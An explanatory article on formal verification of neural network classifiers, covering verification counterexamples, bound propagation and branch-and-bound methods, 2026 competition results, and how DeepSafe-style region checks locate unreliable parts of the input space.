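# Verification Counterexamples as Evidence of Where a Classifier's Robustness Fails

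## What is a verification counterexample, and how is one found?

A neural network classifier is a function that maps an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, to a label from a fixed list. Formal verification of neural networks means trying to prove that a statement about such a function holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in a region, using software called a verifier. If the statement is false, the verifier can often return a specific input that violates it, called a verification counterexample.

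The most valuable property to prove would be that a classifier is correct, but nobody can state that property formally. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that people train networks to recognise cats precisely because they have no mathematical account of what a cat looks like, so they have no definition to check the trained network against. Researchers instead verify properties that they can define. In practice, this is mostly robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the label. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, light vandalism on a stop sign should not make a car's camera system miss the sign.

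### Scores, balls and the critical radius

Take a classifier with n numbers as input and m classes, and write s(x, k) for the score it gives class k on input x. Scores (much of the literature says logits) can be any real numbers. The label is the class with the highest one:

label(x) = the class k with the largest s(x, k)

When two classes tie for the highest score, Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, chooses the one listed first. The small example below needs a rule like this. Many classifiers also pass their scores through a softmax, which rescales them into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the label doesn't change and a verifier can work with the raw scores.

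Then there is the region. A perturbation ball contains every input within a distance ε of a chosen centre x₀:

Ball(x₀, ε) = all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The shape of the ball depends on the distance measure. Most checks on images use the maximum norm, which defines the distance between two inputs as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The ball is then a box in which every pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel change by up to one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image.

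A classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if every input in the ball gets the centre's label. With c for that label, the condition (ties aside) is

s(x, c) > s(x, j) for every x in Ball(x₀, ε) and every class j other than c

This definition does not use the true label. A classifier can be robust around an image it gets wrong, so it makes sense to pick centres that the network labels correctly. The definition also assumes that everything in the ball deserves the same label, a judgement that mathematics cannot supply. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built one of the early verifiers for image classifiers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, and explicitly stated this as an assumption about what a human observer would say.

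The condition above is an untargeted check, which requires that the label not change to any other class. A targeted check rules out a change to one named class t, so it is enough that s(x, c) > s(x, t) throughout the ball. A road-sign classifier might pass the targeted check from "stop" to "speed limit 80" and still fail the untargeted one, because "stop" can change to "yield". An untargeted check on m classes is equivalent to m − 1 targeted checks. An input where t scores higher than c may still not receive the label t, since a third class may score higher than both. To find a counterexample labelled t, the search must require t to score higher than every other class.

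A ball around an input contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at all smaller radii, and a failure of robustness at one radius is also a failure at all larger ones. The critical radius is the largest ε at which the input is still locally robust. It depends on both the input and the network, and it can differ greatly between neighbouring images in a test set.

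### The question a verifier answers

A verifier cannot go through the ball input by input. It turns the property round and searches for an input that breaks it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set this out as a pair of formulas: to prove that a property holds for all x in the region is to show that no x in the region satisfies its negation. For an untargeted check the negation is

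there is an x in Ball(x₀, ε) and a class j other than c with s(x, j) ≥ s(x, c)

In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the specification files define what counts as a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool answers "unsat" if no counterexample exists and "sat" if it has found one, so "sat" means that the network lacks the property being checked.

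A check can end in three ways. A verified result means that no input in the ball violates the property. This guarantee covers only that centre, radius, norm and set of weights. A violated result means that the verifier has found an input in the ball with a different label. This input puts an upper limit on the critical radius and shows one place where the label changes, but it does not show how much of the ball violates the property (the violation rate). An undecided result means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or that its method was too coarse, and is not evidence either way. A complete verifier would settle every query given unlimited time, but in practice its time is limited, so it can also return undecided.

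A "violated" result also requires less trust in the software than a "verified" one. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof has no such quick check, and a bug in the verifier can produce a false "verified" with no visible sign of the error. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers therefore run the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. They accept that tool's answer only if the counterexample works under their rules about rounding error, which they tightened this year. They name machine-checkable proofs of "verified" answers as a long-term goal.

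A counterexample is an input, constructed by the verifier, that the network classifies differently from a neighbouring input. A failed test case, by contrast, is an input that somebody collected and labelled, and the failure means the network is wrong about that input. Testing and verification differ most when the network passes, because a passed verification check covers the whole ball, whereas a passed test, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin stress, covers a single input.

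Verification is more closely related to the adversarial attack, a search (usually by gradient) for a small change that flips the label. A successful attack produces the same kind of counterexample as a verifier, and it is equally strong evidence. The two methods differ only when they find nothing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that an attack exhibits one bad input but cannot exclude a worse one. Huang and colleagues had drawn the same contrast a decade earlier, when they presented an exhaustive search that would find a misclassification if one existed among the manipulations it covered. An attack that finds nothing should therefore be counted as an undecided check, however hard the attacker tried.

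### A network to work by hand

The following classifier has two inputs, two classes and two hidden neurons. It uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the most common non-linear function in networks that people verify.

score A = 1

score B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At any input, one of the two ReLUs is zero and the other equals the gap between x₁ and x₂, so B is |x₁ − x₂|. At the centre (0.5, 0.5), B is 0 and the label is A. In the maximum norm, each coordinate may move by ε, so the gap can reach 2ε, and the label can change once 2ε exceeds 1. The critical radius is therefore 0.5. At exactly that radius, B ties with A at 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the tie goes to A because it is the first class in the list.

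A person spots this by simplifying the formula. The formula for a network with a million neurons does not simplify, so software must reach the same answers another way. Most leading verifiers use some version of three stages.

#### Gradient search

Searching directly for a counterexample is the useful step that takes the least computation. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball, computes the direction in which the rival class's score gains fastest on the score of the centre's class, takes a step in that direction, projects the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats.

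With ε = 0.6, both coordinates range over [−0.1, 1.1]. If the search starts at (0.7, 0.4), score B is 0.3 and grows as x₁ rises and x₂ falls. A few steps move the point to the corner (1.1, −0.1), where B = 1.2 exceeds A = 1. This point is a counterexample, so the check ends with the result "violated". Starting exactly at the centre would have been a mistake, because both ReLUs have their kink there and common software reports a slope of zero. Random restarts guard against this problem, and a search can use many of them. To remove images with findable counterexamples from one competition benchmark, its designers ran PGD for 100 steps from 1,000 starting points.

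With ε = 0.3, the same search climbs to (0.8, 0.2), where B = 0.6, and stops without finding a counterexample. This does not prove that none exists.

#### Bound propagation

The second stage attempts a proof by passing the whole ball through the network at once, layer by layer, and tracking a range that is guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the lowest possible score of the centre's class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the property holds.

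The crudest version, interval bound propagation, stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It computes the upper bound of a weighted sum from the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. At ε = 0.3, both coordinates lie in [0.2, 0.8], so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie in [−0.6, 0.6]. Each ReLU output then lies in [0, 0.6], and adding the two gives B ≤ 1.2. Since A is 1, this bound doesn't settle whether B can exceed A.

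The bound is correct but loose. To reach 1.2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 0.6 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 0.6, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they varied independently, and the resulting error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect in passing. When they replaced better bounds with interval bounds at some intermediate points, the output bounds moved by roughly 2.5 to 5.6 in networks of depth four and by more than 700 in one of depth six.

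CROWN, the method behind most current tools, replaces the two fixed ends with straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive. Then

λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U/(U − L) · (z − L)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN chains these inequalities backwards from the output until each score has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the original input. Dependencies between neurons survive the trip. In the example, write d for x₁ − x₂, with L = −0.6 and U = 0.6. The first ReLU is at most 0.5d + 0.3 and the second at most −0.5d + 0.3. The d terms cancel and B ≤ 0.6, which is a proof on the spot. Larger networks rarely cancel so neatly. A refinement, α-CROWN, treats the slopes λ as adjustable and tunes them by gradient ascent until the bounds are as tight as it can get them.

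All these methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property, barring bugs and rounding errors. They may still fail to prove a true property, in which case the result is undecided.

#### Branch and bound

The verifier then splits the problem into easier pieces. It picks a neuron whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball, and treats the two cases separately.

Plain interval bounds can also verify the ball at ε = 0.3, as the straight lines did above, if it is split once on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 0.6, so B ≤ 0.6. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other half. The two halves cover the ball, so B stays below 1 throughout it.

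On a real network, the verifier repeats this process. It drops every piece where the bounds give a proof, splits the rest again, and stops early if it finds a genuine counterexample. Once every ReLU in a piece has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and linear programming can check the piece exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but it can be very slow because k neurons of uncertain sign allow up to 2ᵏ pieces. Robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as shown in 2017, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

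Much of the engineering since then has aimed to reduce the computation each piece needs. β-CROWN uses Lagrange multipliers to include the sign constraints in the bound computation, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of pieces in one batch. Other additions include cutting planes, which are extra inequalities the verifier derives from combinations of signs it has already ruled out. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input box is often more efficient than splitting the neurons.

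None of these stages returns a critical radius, so finding one requires repeated checks at different radii. The two checks above put the example's critical radius between 0.3 and 0.6. A check at 0.45 succeeds (B is at most 0.9) and one at 0.525 fails (B reaches 1.05). Continuing to halve the interval narrows it towards 0.5. Ladner and Althoff bracket a different quantity in a similar way, using attacks for one bound and a binary search over verification queries for the other. If verification is undecided between the two bounds, it leaves a gap that further attacks cannot close.

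### The older route through logic and integer programming

Early verifiers handed the whole network to a general-purpose solver. Albarghouthi calls this family constraint-based, as against the abstraction-based methods that propagate sets. The trick is that a ReLU with input z and output y has an exact description in logic:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

The full formula combines one such clause for every neuron with the equations for the weighted sums, the limits of the ball and the negated property. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for numbers that satisfy the whole formula, and any it finds give a counterexample. In the example at ε = 0.6, x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −0.1 satisfy it. Bollig uses this translation to show that verification of ReLU networks is decidable, because the resulting formulas belong to linear real arithmetic, a logic which has an algorithm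 that always terminates with the right answer. Huang and colleagues' tool used an SMT solver called Z3 and worked through the network layer by layer over a discretised region.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same problem as an optimisation. Each ReLU whose input has uncertain sign gets a binary variable a and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a and y ≤ z − L·(1 − a). These force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises the rival class's score minus the score of the centre's class.

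Both encodings are exact but slow on large networks. Newer tools still use them, and α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of recent years, uses an integer program for smaller networks. Verification has become faster on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 neurons each. In 2017, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

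### Where the tools stood in 2026

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 checks on 467 networks, and the organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The checks cover more than image classifiers. Some test whether a controller keeps a drone stable or whether a predicted power flow stays within a grid's limits. Every check specifies a bounded region of inputs and a property that must hold throughout it.

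Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Vibecheck's makers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. The tool received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track.

Of the 3,373 checks, α,β-CROWN verified 1,982 (59 per cent), found counterexamples in 1,182 (35 per cent), got one wrong, and left 208 (6 per cent) undecided. The undecided share varies widely between benchmarks. Nearly a third of the checks come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, while 199 of the 208 undecided checks come from six image classification benchmarks. α,β-CROWN left 22 per cent of the checks in those six undecided. The table gives its results on them, with safeNLP and the largest network for comparison.

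| Benchmark | Network | Checks | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | two layers, about 4,000 parameters | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional, 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CORA | fully connected, 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
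| Traffic signs | binarised, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | two or three layers, about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every check on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the checks on transformers two thousand times smaller. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 checks perturb only one pixel, while the transformer checks perturb all of them. Transformers also multiply neurons by one another and contain softmax inside their layers, and straight lines approximate these functions poorly. No tool verified any of the checks on the traffic-sign networks. These networks round their internal values to plus or minus one, so their gradients provide little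 information.

The undecided shares do not apply to ordinary images, because benchmark designers remove the easy cases. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. A better estimate comes from the preparation of the certified-training benchmark. Its author ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test properties for each of six networks trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds per check. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out, and the rate ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent depending on the network.

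One entrant, SuperSimple, helps show what each stage contributes because it runs only a PGD search followed by CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent of the winner's count, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent of the winner's count. The first percentage is high partly because 662 of those counterexamples are from safeNLP. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples to the winner's 520, and 383 proofs to the winner's 1,564. The results still suggest that a few minutes of gradient search will often find a counterexample when one exists, and that most of the machinery of a modern verifier is used to prove that none exists.

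Gradient search does not always find a counterexample when one exists. SoundnessBench is a set of 60 synthetic checks, some with planted counterexamples in places that gradient search has trouble reaching. SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45 (it also made its one mistake on this benchmark). Taking the empty gradient searches as a sign of robustness would have been wrong for at least 45 of the 60 checks. This is an extreme case because the counterexamples were planted, and nobody knows how common such well-hidden counterexamples are in networks trained for real tasks.

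The proofs also deserve some suspicion. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that it had verified all 200 checks, 77 more than the overall winner. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. No competitor produced a counterexample on this one, so the organisers had no grounds for a penalty, but the 200 proofs remain unconfirmed.

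### What remains out of reach

Every result above covers a bounded region of inputs, and for image classifiers that region is tiny. A proof for each of 10,000 test images still covers almost none of the space of possible images. The competition includes checks over an entire input space, but only for controllers with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Memory is a more immediate obstacle because standard implementations have to fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent for bound propagation on wide networks. This reduction disappeared during branch and bound, when the tunable slopes of α-CROWN, one set for every neuron in every open piece, used the most memory. They took up about 1.5 gigabytes for a network with 1.5 megabytes of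 weights.

Large language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking every possible input up to some length is infeasible. The number of token sequences grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case query all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Methods that look inside the model avoid enumerating inputs, but their bounds become loose almost immediately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify properties of single attention layers in GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. At the second layer, with ε = 0.001, CROWN certified 0.2 per cent of the queries and a purpose-built method certified 47.9 per cent. Ladner and Althoff, who also verify GPT-2 one layer at a time, state that current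 verifiers do not scale to the full model.

The workable compromise for text is the one used in the safeNLP benchmark. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to thirty numbers, and a small classifier sorts the results, for instance by whether the sentence asks if the speaker is a machine. The verifier examines only the classifier, on boxes drawn around the paraphrases of a known sentence. It reaches a verdict on every check within twenty seconds, but the language model remains unverified.

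## How do counterexamples show which parts of the input space are unreliable?

When a check ends in "sat", the verifier returns one input that satisfies all the constraints in the query. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues explain this for the open-source verifier Marabou in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. The verifier may return any input that satisfies the constraints, so the counterexample need not be typical or the failure nearest the centre of the ball. Most of what it shows about where the classifier is unreliable therefore comes from the query's design.

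### What one counterexample locates

In the two-input classifier worked by hand above, with centre (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.6, the label changes wherever x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1. Within the box, this happens in two small triangles at the opposite corners (1.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.1). Gradient search found the first corner, but that point doesn't reveal the second triangle. It isn't the nearest failure either, because points just beyond (1, 0) have the label B and lie barely more than 0.5 from the centre.

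The position of a counterexample also depends on the algorithm that finds it. Gradient search moves outwards for as long as the rival class keeps gaining, so many of its counterexamples lie on the edge of the ball. Solvers based on the simplex method move between the corners of a flat-sided region, so they tend to return a corner. The pattern in a set of counterexamples therefore partly reflects how the software searches.

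ReLU networks are continuous, so if the rival class scores strictly higher at a counterexample, it also scores higher at all points close enough to it, though that region may be tiny. The label must also change somewhere on the straight line from the centre to the counterexample. Repeatedly halving that line and running the network at the midpoints finds such a change, at (1, 0) in the example, with almost no computation. But this locates the boundary in only one direction, while the input space for a 28-by-28 digit image has 784 dimensions.

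### Narrowing the location

An analyst learns more from a violated check if she has chosen the region so that a failure anywhere in it is informative. Suppose she cuts the box in the example into quarters through its centre. Where both inputs are at least 0.5, they can differ by at most 0.6, so that quarter passes. So does the quarter where both are at most 0.5. The other two fail, so four checks are enough to find both triangles. Cutting each of n dimensions once gives 2ⁿ pieces, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit. That is too many to check for images, so someone has to choose which regions to check.

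Shrinking the radius brings the counterexample closer to the centre. Just above the critical radius, any counterexample is nearly the closest possible. Critical radii at many centres show where the label is easiest to change. But they only mark where failure begins, and failures may be rarer further out. Bellotti and colleagues saw something like this in a network that parks a simulated car using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They took three situations with a risk of collision, listed dangerous outputs for each (such as strong acceleration to the left), and ran 1,000 checks at each level of noise in the lidar signal. Dangerous outputs became more common at first as the noise grew. With Gaussian noise, the network produced the leftward acceleration in 11 per cent of cases. Past a noise intensity of about 0.6, it did so less often because the car increasingly stood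 still.

A series of growing balls could not show that pattern, because each ball contains the previous one and therefore all its failures. Bellotti and colleagues sampled individual noisy readings and left checks over ranges of inputs to future work, so their result is closer to testing than to a proof about a region. It still describes where the network fails more usefully than a single critical radius would.

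An analyst can also hold some inputs fixed and let the others vary. If the check fails, changing the varied inputs is enough to cause the failure. To find more counterexamples, she has to change the query, because a deterministic solver returns the same point each time it is given the same query. She can exclude a small ball around the first counterexample and search again, but in many dimensions she could keep doing this indefinitely without leaving the same failing region. Running a separate query for each wrong label takes fewer queries and shows which wrong labels the classifier gives in the region being checked.

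### How DeepSafe chooses its regions

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) combined most of these ideas in *DeepSafe*, which uses labelled data to look for regions where a single label is correct throughout. They objected that checks around individual inputs give very limited guarantees and do not show which regions to examine. Requiring every pair of neighbouring inputs to share a label would not work either, because neighbours on opposite sides of a legitimate class boundary should have different labels.

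Gopinath and colleagues start with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that ignores labels. It picks k random centres, assigns each data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until no point changes cluster. They first run it with k set to the number of labels in the data. If a cluster contains more than one label, they run k-means again inside it, with k set to the number of labels in that cluster, and continue until every cluster has only one label.

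Suppose six training points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 6, 7.5 and 8. The point at 6 is labeled circle, and the others are labeled star. With k = 2, the first round of clustering produces {1, 2, 3} and {6, 7.5, 8}. The second cluster has mixed labels, so another round splits it into {6} and {7.5, 8}. Each cluster now has only one label, and the stars are in two clusters because the circle lies between them.

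Each cluster then becomes a ball around its centroid, the mean of its points. DeepSafe sets the radius to the points' average distance from the centroid rather than the distance to the furthest point, because the outskirts of a cluster may be sparsely populated and a different label may be correct there. The cluster {1, 2, 3} has its centroid at 2 and an average distance of 0.67, so its region runs from 1.33 to 2.67 and leaves out two of the three points that produced it. The circle at 6 has a radius of zero, so it gets no region.

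Everything after this depends on an assumption that Gopinath and colleagues call Hypothesis 1. For a cluster with centroid cen, reduced radius r and label l, it is

if ‖x − cen‖ ≤ r, then the true label of x is l

They expect this to hold in dense clusters but not necessarily in sparse ones, so they rank the clusters by density and check the densest. They measure density crudely, as the number of points divided by the average distance. In the example, the pair at 7.5 and 8 has a density of 8, while the three points at 1, 2 and 3 have a density of 4.5. One might also expect the measure to divide by volume rather than distance. A cluster of 1,000 points with an average distance of 10 has the same density as a cluster of 100 points with an average distance of 1, although in five dimensions the first cluster's ball has 100,000 times the volume.

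### One query for each wrong label

For every label l′ other than l, DeepSafe runs a targeted check, in which the solver looks for an input that satisfies

‖x − cen‖ ≤ r and s(x, l′) ≥ s(x, l)

An ordinary local robustness check compares the network's labels with its own label at the centre, whereas DeepSafe compares them with the label of the data. So if the network misclassifies the centroid, the centroid is a counterexample. If Hypothesis 1 holds for the cluster, the network misclassifies every counterexample or, at best, has a tie on it.

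The solver was Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that Katz, Barrett and others published in the same year. It usually settles satisfiable queries faster than unsatisfiable ones, so Gopinath and colleagues start with the wrong label that scores highest at the centroid, which they expect to be the most likely to have a counterexample. Queries over small regions are also easier to solve, because fewer ReLU inputs can change sign within them. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel.

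Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu data by straight-line distance (the L2 norm), but Reluplex can only handle constraints made of linear pieces, and the L2 ball is round. They therefore ran the checks in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates, and kept the same r. They justify the switch by stating that a vector's L1 norm is at most its L2 norm. This is a misprint, because the L1 norm is always at least as large as the L2 norm. For example, a point 3 units to the right and 4 units up is 5 units away in the L2 norm and 7 in the L1 norm.

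Their conclusion still holds after the correction. Since L1 distances are at least as large as L2 distances, every point within L1 distance r of the centroid is also within L2 distance r. The solver therefore searched inside the cluster's ball, so any counterexample it found belongs to the cluster. But a proof covers only the part of the ball that the solver searched, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge. In five dimensions, the L1 ball has volume (2⁵/5!)·r⁵, or about 0.27r⁵, and the L2 ball has volume (8π²/15)·r⁵, or about 5.26r⁵. For a "safe" ACAS Xu cluster, Reluplex therefore verified only about 5 per cent of the volume of a ball that DeepSafe had already shrunk.

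### Results on collision avoidance

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It chooses among five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the comparison of scores is reversed. Gopinath and colleagues clustered 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one of the 45 networks. This gave 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging about 375 inputs each, and 146 clusters with a single input.

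They checked the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Verified against all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Verified against some wrong labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

The outcomes in the 2017 preprint account for 36 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other four. The nine partial results are still somewhat useful where certain mistakes matter more than others, as when classifying traffic lights.

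The network's developers told Gopinath and colleagues that a counterexample was more likely to be a real error if it had the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Reluplex therefore searched the six clusters with counterexamples again, this time on two flat slices through each cluster where only distance and bearing could vary. One slice fixed the other three inputs at their values at the centroid. The other fixed them at the cluster's most common combination and had a smaller radius so that it stayed inside the ball.

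In two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. The other four clusters had counterexamples, including encounters where the network advised a strong left turn when a strong right turn was correct, and one where it advised a strong right turn when there was no conflict. The experts accepted these as valid but regarded them as small-range or borderline cases rather than crucial ones.

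This second round shows much more about where the errors are. A counterexample in the full ball might combine a heading and two speeds that rarely occur together in that cluster. A counterexample on the slice through the most common combination is an error at a particular distance and bearing, in a type of encounter that appears many times in the data. The other two clusters had no counterexamples on their slices, but each of their balls still contains the counterexample Reluplex found earlier. Two planes have zero volume in a five-dimensional ball, and other combinations of heading and speed in the same cluster went unchecked.

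### Results on handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. The 60,000 training images produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image, averaging fewer than 13 images each, and 3,029 clusters with a single image. About one training image in twenty therefore had no region around it. Gopinath and colleagues used the L1 norm for both clustering and checking this time, which avoided the earlier mismatch between norms. They checked the ten densest clusters, again allowing 12 hours for each.

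Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten clusters, for 88 of 90 queries. In eight clusters, it found an input for each of the nine wrong labels where that label scored at least as high as the right one. In the two densest, it did so for every wrong label except the one with the lowest score at the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues turned the counterexamples into images and validated them by eye. The images show a 1 that the network misclassified as an 8, a 4 and a 3.

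These results show that the network is not robust, but they give little information about where it is more or less reliable. Because all the regions fail on almost every label, an analyst cannot compare regions that pass with regions that fail, and the natural conclusion is that the radius was too large for this network anywhere. Smaller radii might have revealed differences between clusters, because some would probably have started to pass before others. Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised, since MNIST networks were already known to be very easy to fool.

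### How far the clusters map the input space

One problem with reading the ACAS Xu results as a map of 18 reliable areas and 4 or 6 unreliable ones is that the clusters differ in radius. A larger ball contains more inputs, so it is more likely to contain a counterexample. A failed cluster may therefore be less reliable than a verified one, or it may only be bigger. Telling which would require comparing the critical radii at the centroids, in the same norm.

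Most of the input space also remains unchecked. The 40 clusters are 0.6 per cent of those with more than one input, and the ten MNIST clusters are 0.2 per cent. Gopinath and colleagues did not choose them at random. They chose dense clusters because the assumption about true labels is safest there, but a network also has the most data to learn from in dense areas. A failure there is therefore more surprising than one elsewhere, and passing a check there gives less assurance about the rest of the space. They suspect that networks are less accurate near the edges of clusters, where data are thin, and suggest checking these areas further. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it because they left out the sparse clusters and trimmed the edges off the dense ones.

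A query still running after 12 hours should not be treated as likely to be safe, even though Reluplex tends to finish sooner when a counterexample exists. Good tools failed to find many of the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench. The three clusters that timed out on every label should therefore stay blank on the map, and the nine partly verified clusters are blank for the labels that Reluplex did not settle.

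Even in a verified cluster, whether the label is correct depends on the data. The conference version of the paper, *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018), describes a safe region as one where the network is guaranteed to classify every input correctly. The solver proves only that the network gives every input in the searched region the cluster's label. Hypothesis 1 is the assumption that this label is correct, and no solver can check it. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 preprint that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster and the network can agree on a label that is wrong for some of the inputs. Domain experts did confirm the 18 safe ACAS Xu clusters, which is better support than the hypothesis alone. Confirming thousands of clusters for an image classifier would take a great deal of expert time.

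### Checking one feature at a time

In many applications, the inputs are named quantities, and an engineer would rather know which of them the prediction depends on than get the coordinates of a ball in the input space. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, give guidance for this case, based on a study with Pakdamanian of a neural network predictor for cars that share control with a human driver. Their running example is a classifier that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. They run untargeted checks on it as well as targeted ones, which can show, for instance, that no change to the input within a given distance turns a "fast" prediction into a "slow" one.

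They also define sensitivity as the smallest change to a single feature that alters the prediction while all the other features stay fixed. A verifier finds it through repeated checks, as it does a critical radius. The smaller the change, the more sensitive the network is to that feature. Increases and decreases can have separate limits, and a large difference between them may reveal a bias in the network. These limits define a range for each feature within which the prediction provably stays the same.

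If the centre moves to (0.7, 0.5), the two-input classifier's inputs differ by 0.2 and its label is A. The label changes after x₁ rises by 0.8 or falls by 1.2. The fall has to be larger because the difference must shrink to zero before it can grow in the other direction. An engineer would learn that the classifier is less robust here to increases in x₁ than to decreases.

Combining these ranges would be a mistake. At the original centre, (0.5, 0.5), either input can move by 1 on its own without changing the label, but if both move at once in opposite directions, the label changes when each has moved slightly more than 0.5. Single-feature checks examine only the lines through the input parallel to the axes, so they cannot find a failure that requires two features to change at once. The ranges also depend on the units, so a change of 0.1 in speed can be compared with a change of 0.1 in angle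 only after someone has decided how to scale them.

Grese and Pasareanu also adapt DeepSafe. They keep its clusters, but instead of testing each one at the radius given by the data, they use the verifier to search for the largest radius around the centroid that it can verify. This gives a graded result for each cluster, so a cluster that would fail at DeepSafe's radius can still yield a smaller safe region. They expect these regions to be larger than the ones around individual inputs, because each comes from several inputs with the same label, but the method does not guarantee this. They suggest that a deployed system could check whether a new input falls inside a safe region. An input outside all of them would not necessarily be unsafe, since it might be in an area that nobody had checked.

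### Regions from physics and from neuron activity

Collision avoidance allows another way to choose regions, because the motion of aircraft determines when each advisory is safe. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used linear constraints to define the regions where each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to check whether the network ever gives an unsafe one. This approach doesn't require clusters or the assumption that nearby inputs should have the same label. A counterexample is an encounter between two aircraft in which the network gives an advisory outside its safe region. Few image classifiers could use this method, because there are no known equations that define which images should be labeled "cat".

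In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues used the activity inside the network to define regions of image inputs. They examined networks that estimate how far an aeroplane is from a runway's centre line, given a picture of the runway. These networks output numbers rather than classes, but the method was first used on classifiers. A tool called Prophecy records which neurons are on and off for each image in a labelled data set, then fits a decision tree that uses this pattern to predict whether the output will satisfy a property. One rule it produced for a large network from Boeing is that if five particular neurons are off, the estimated distance is within a metre of the true distance. The rule held for 1,792 images.

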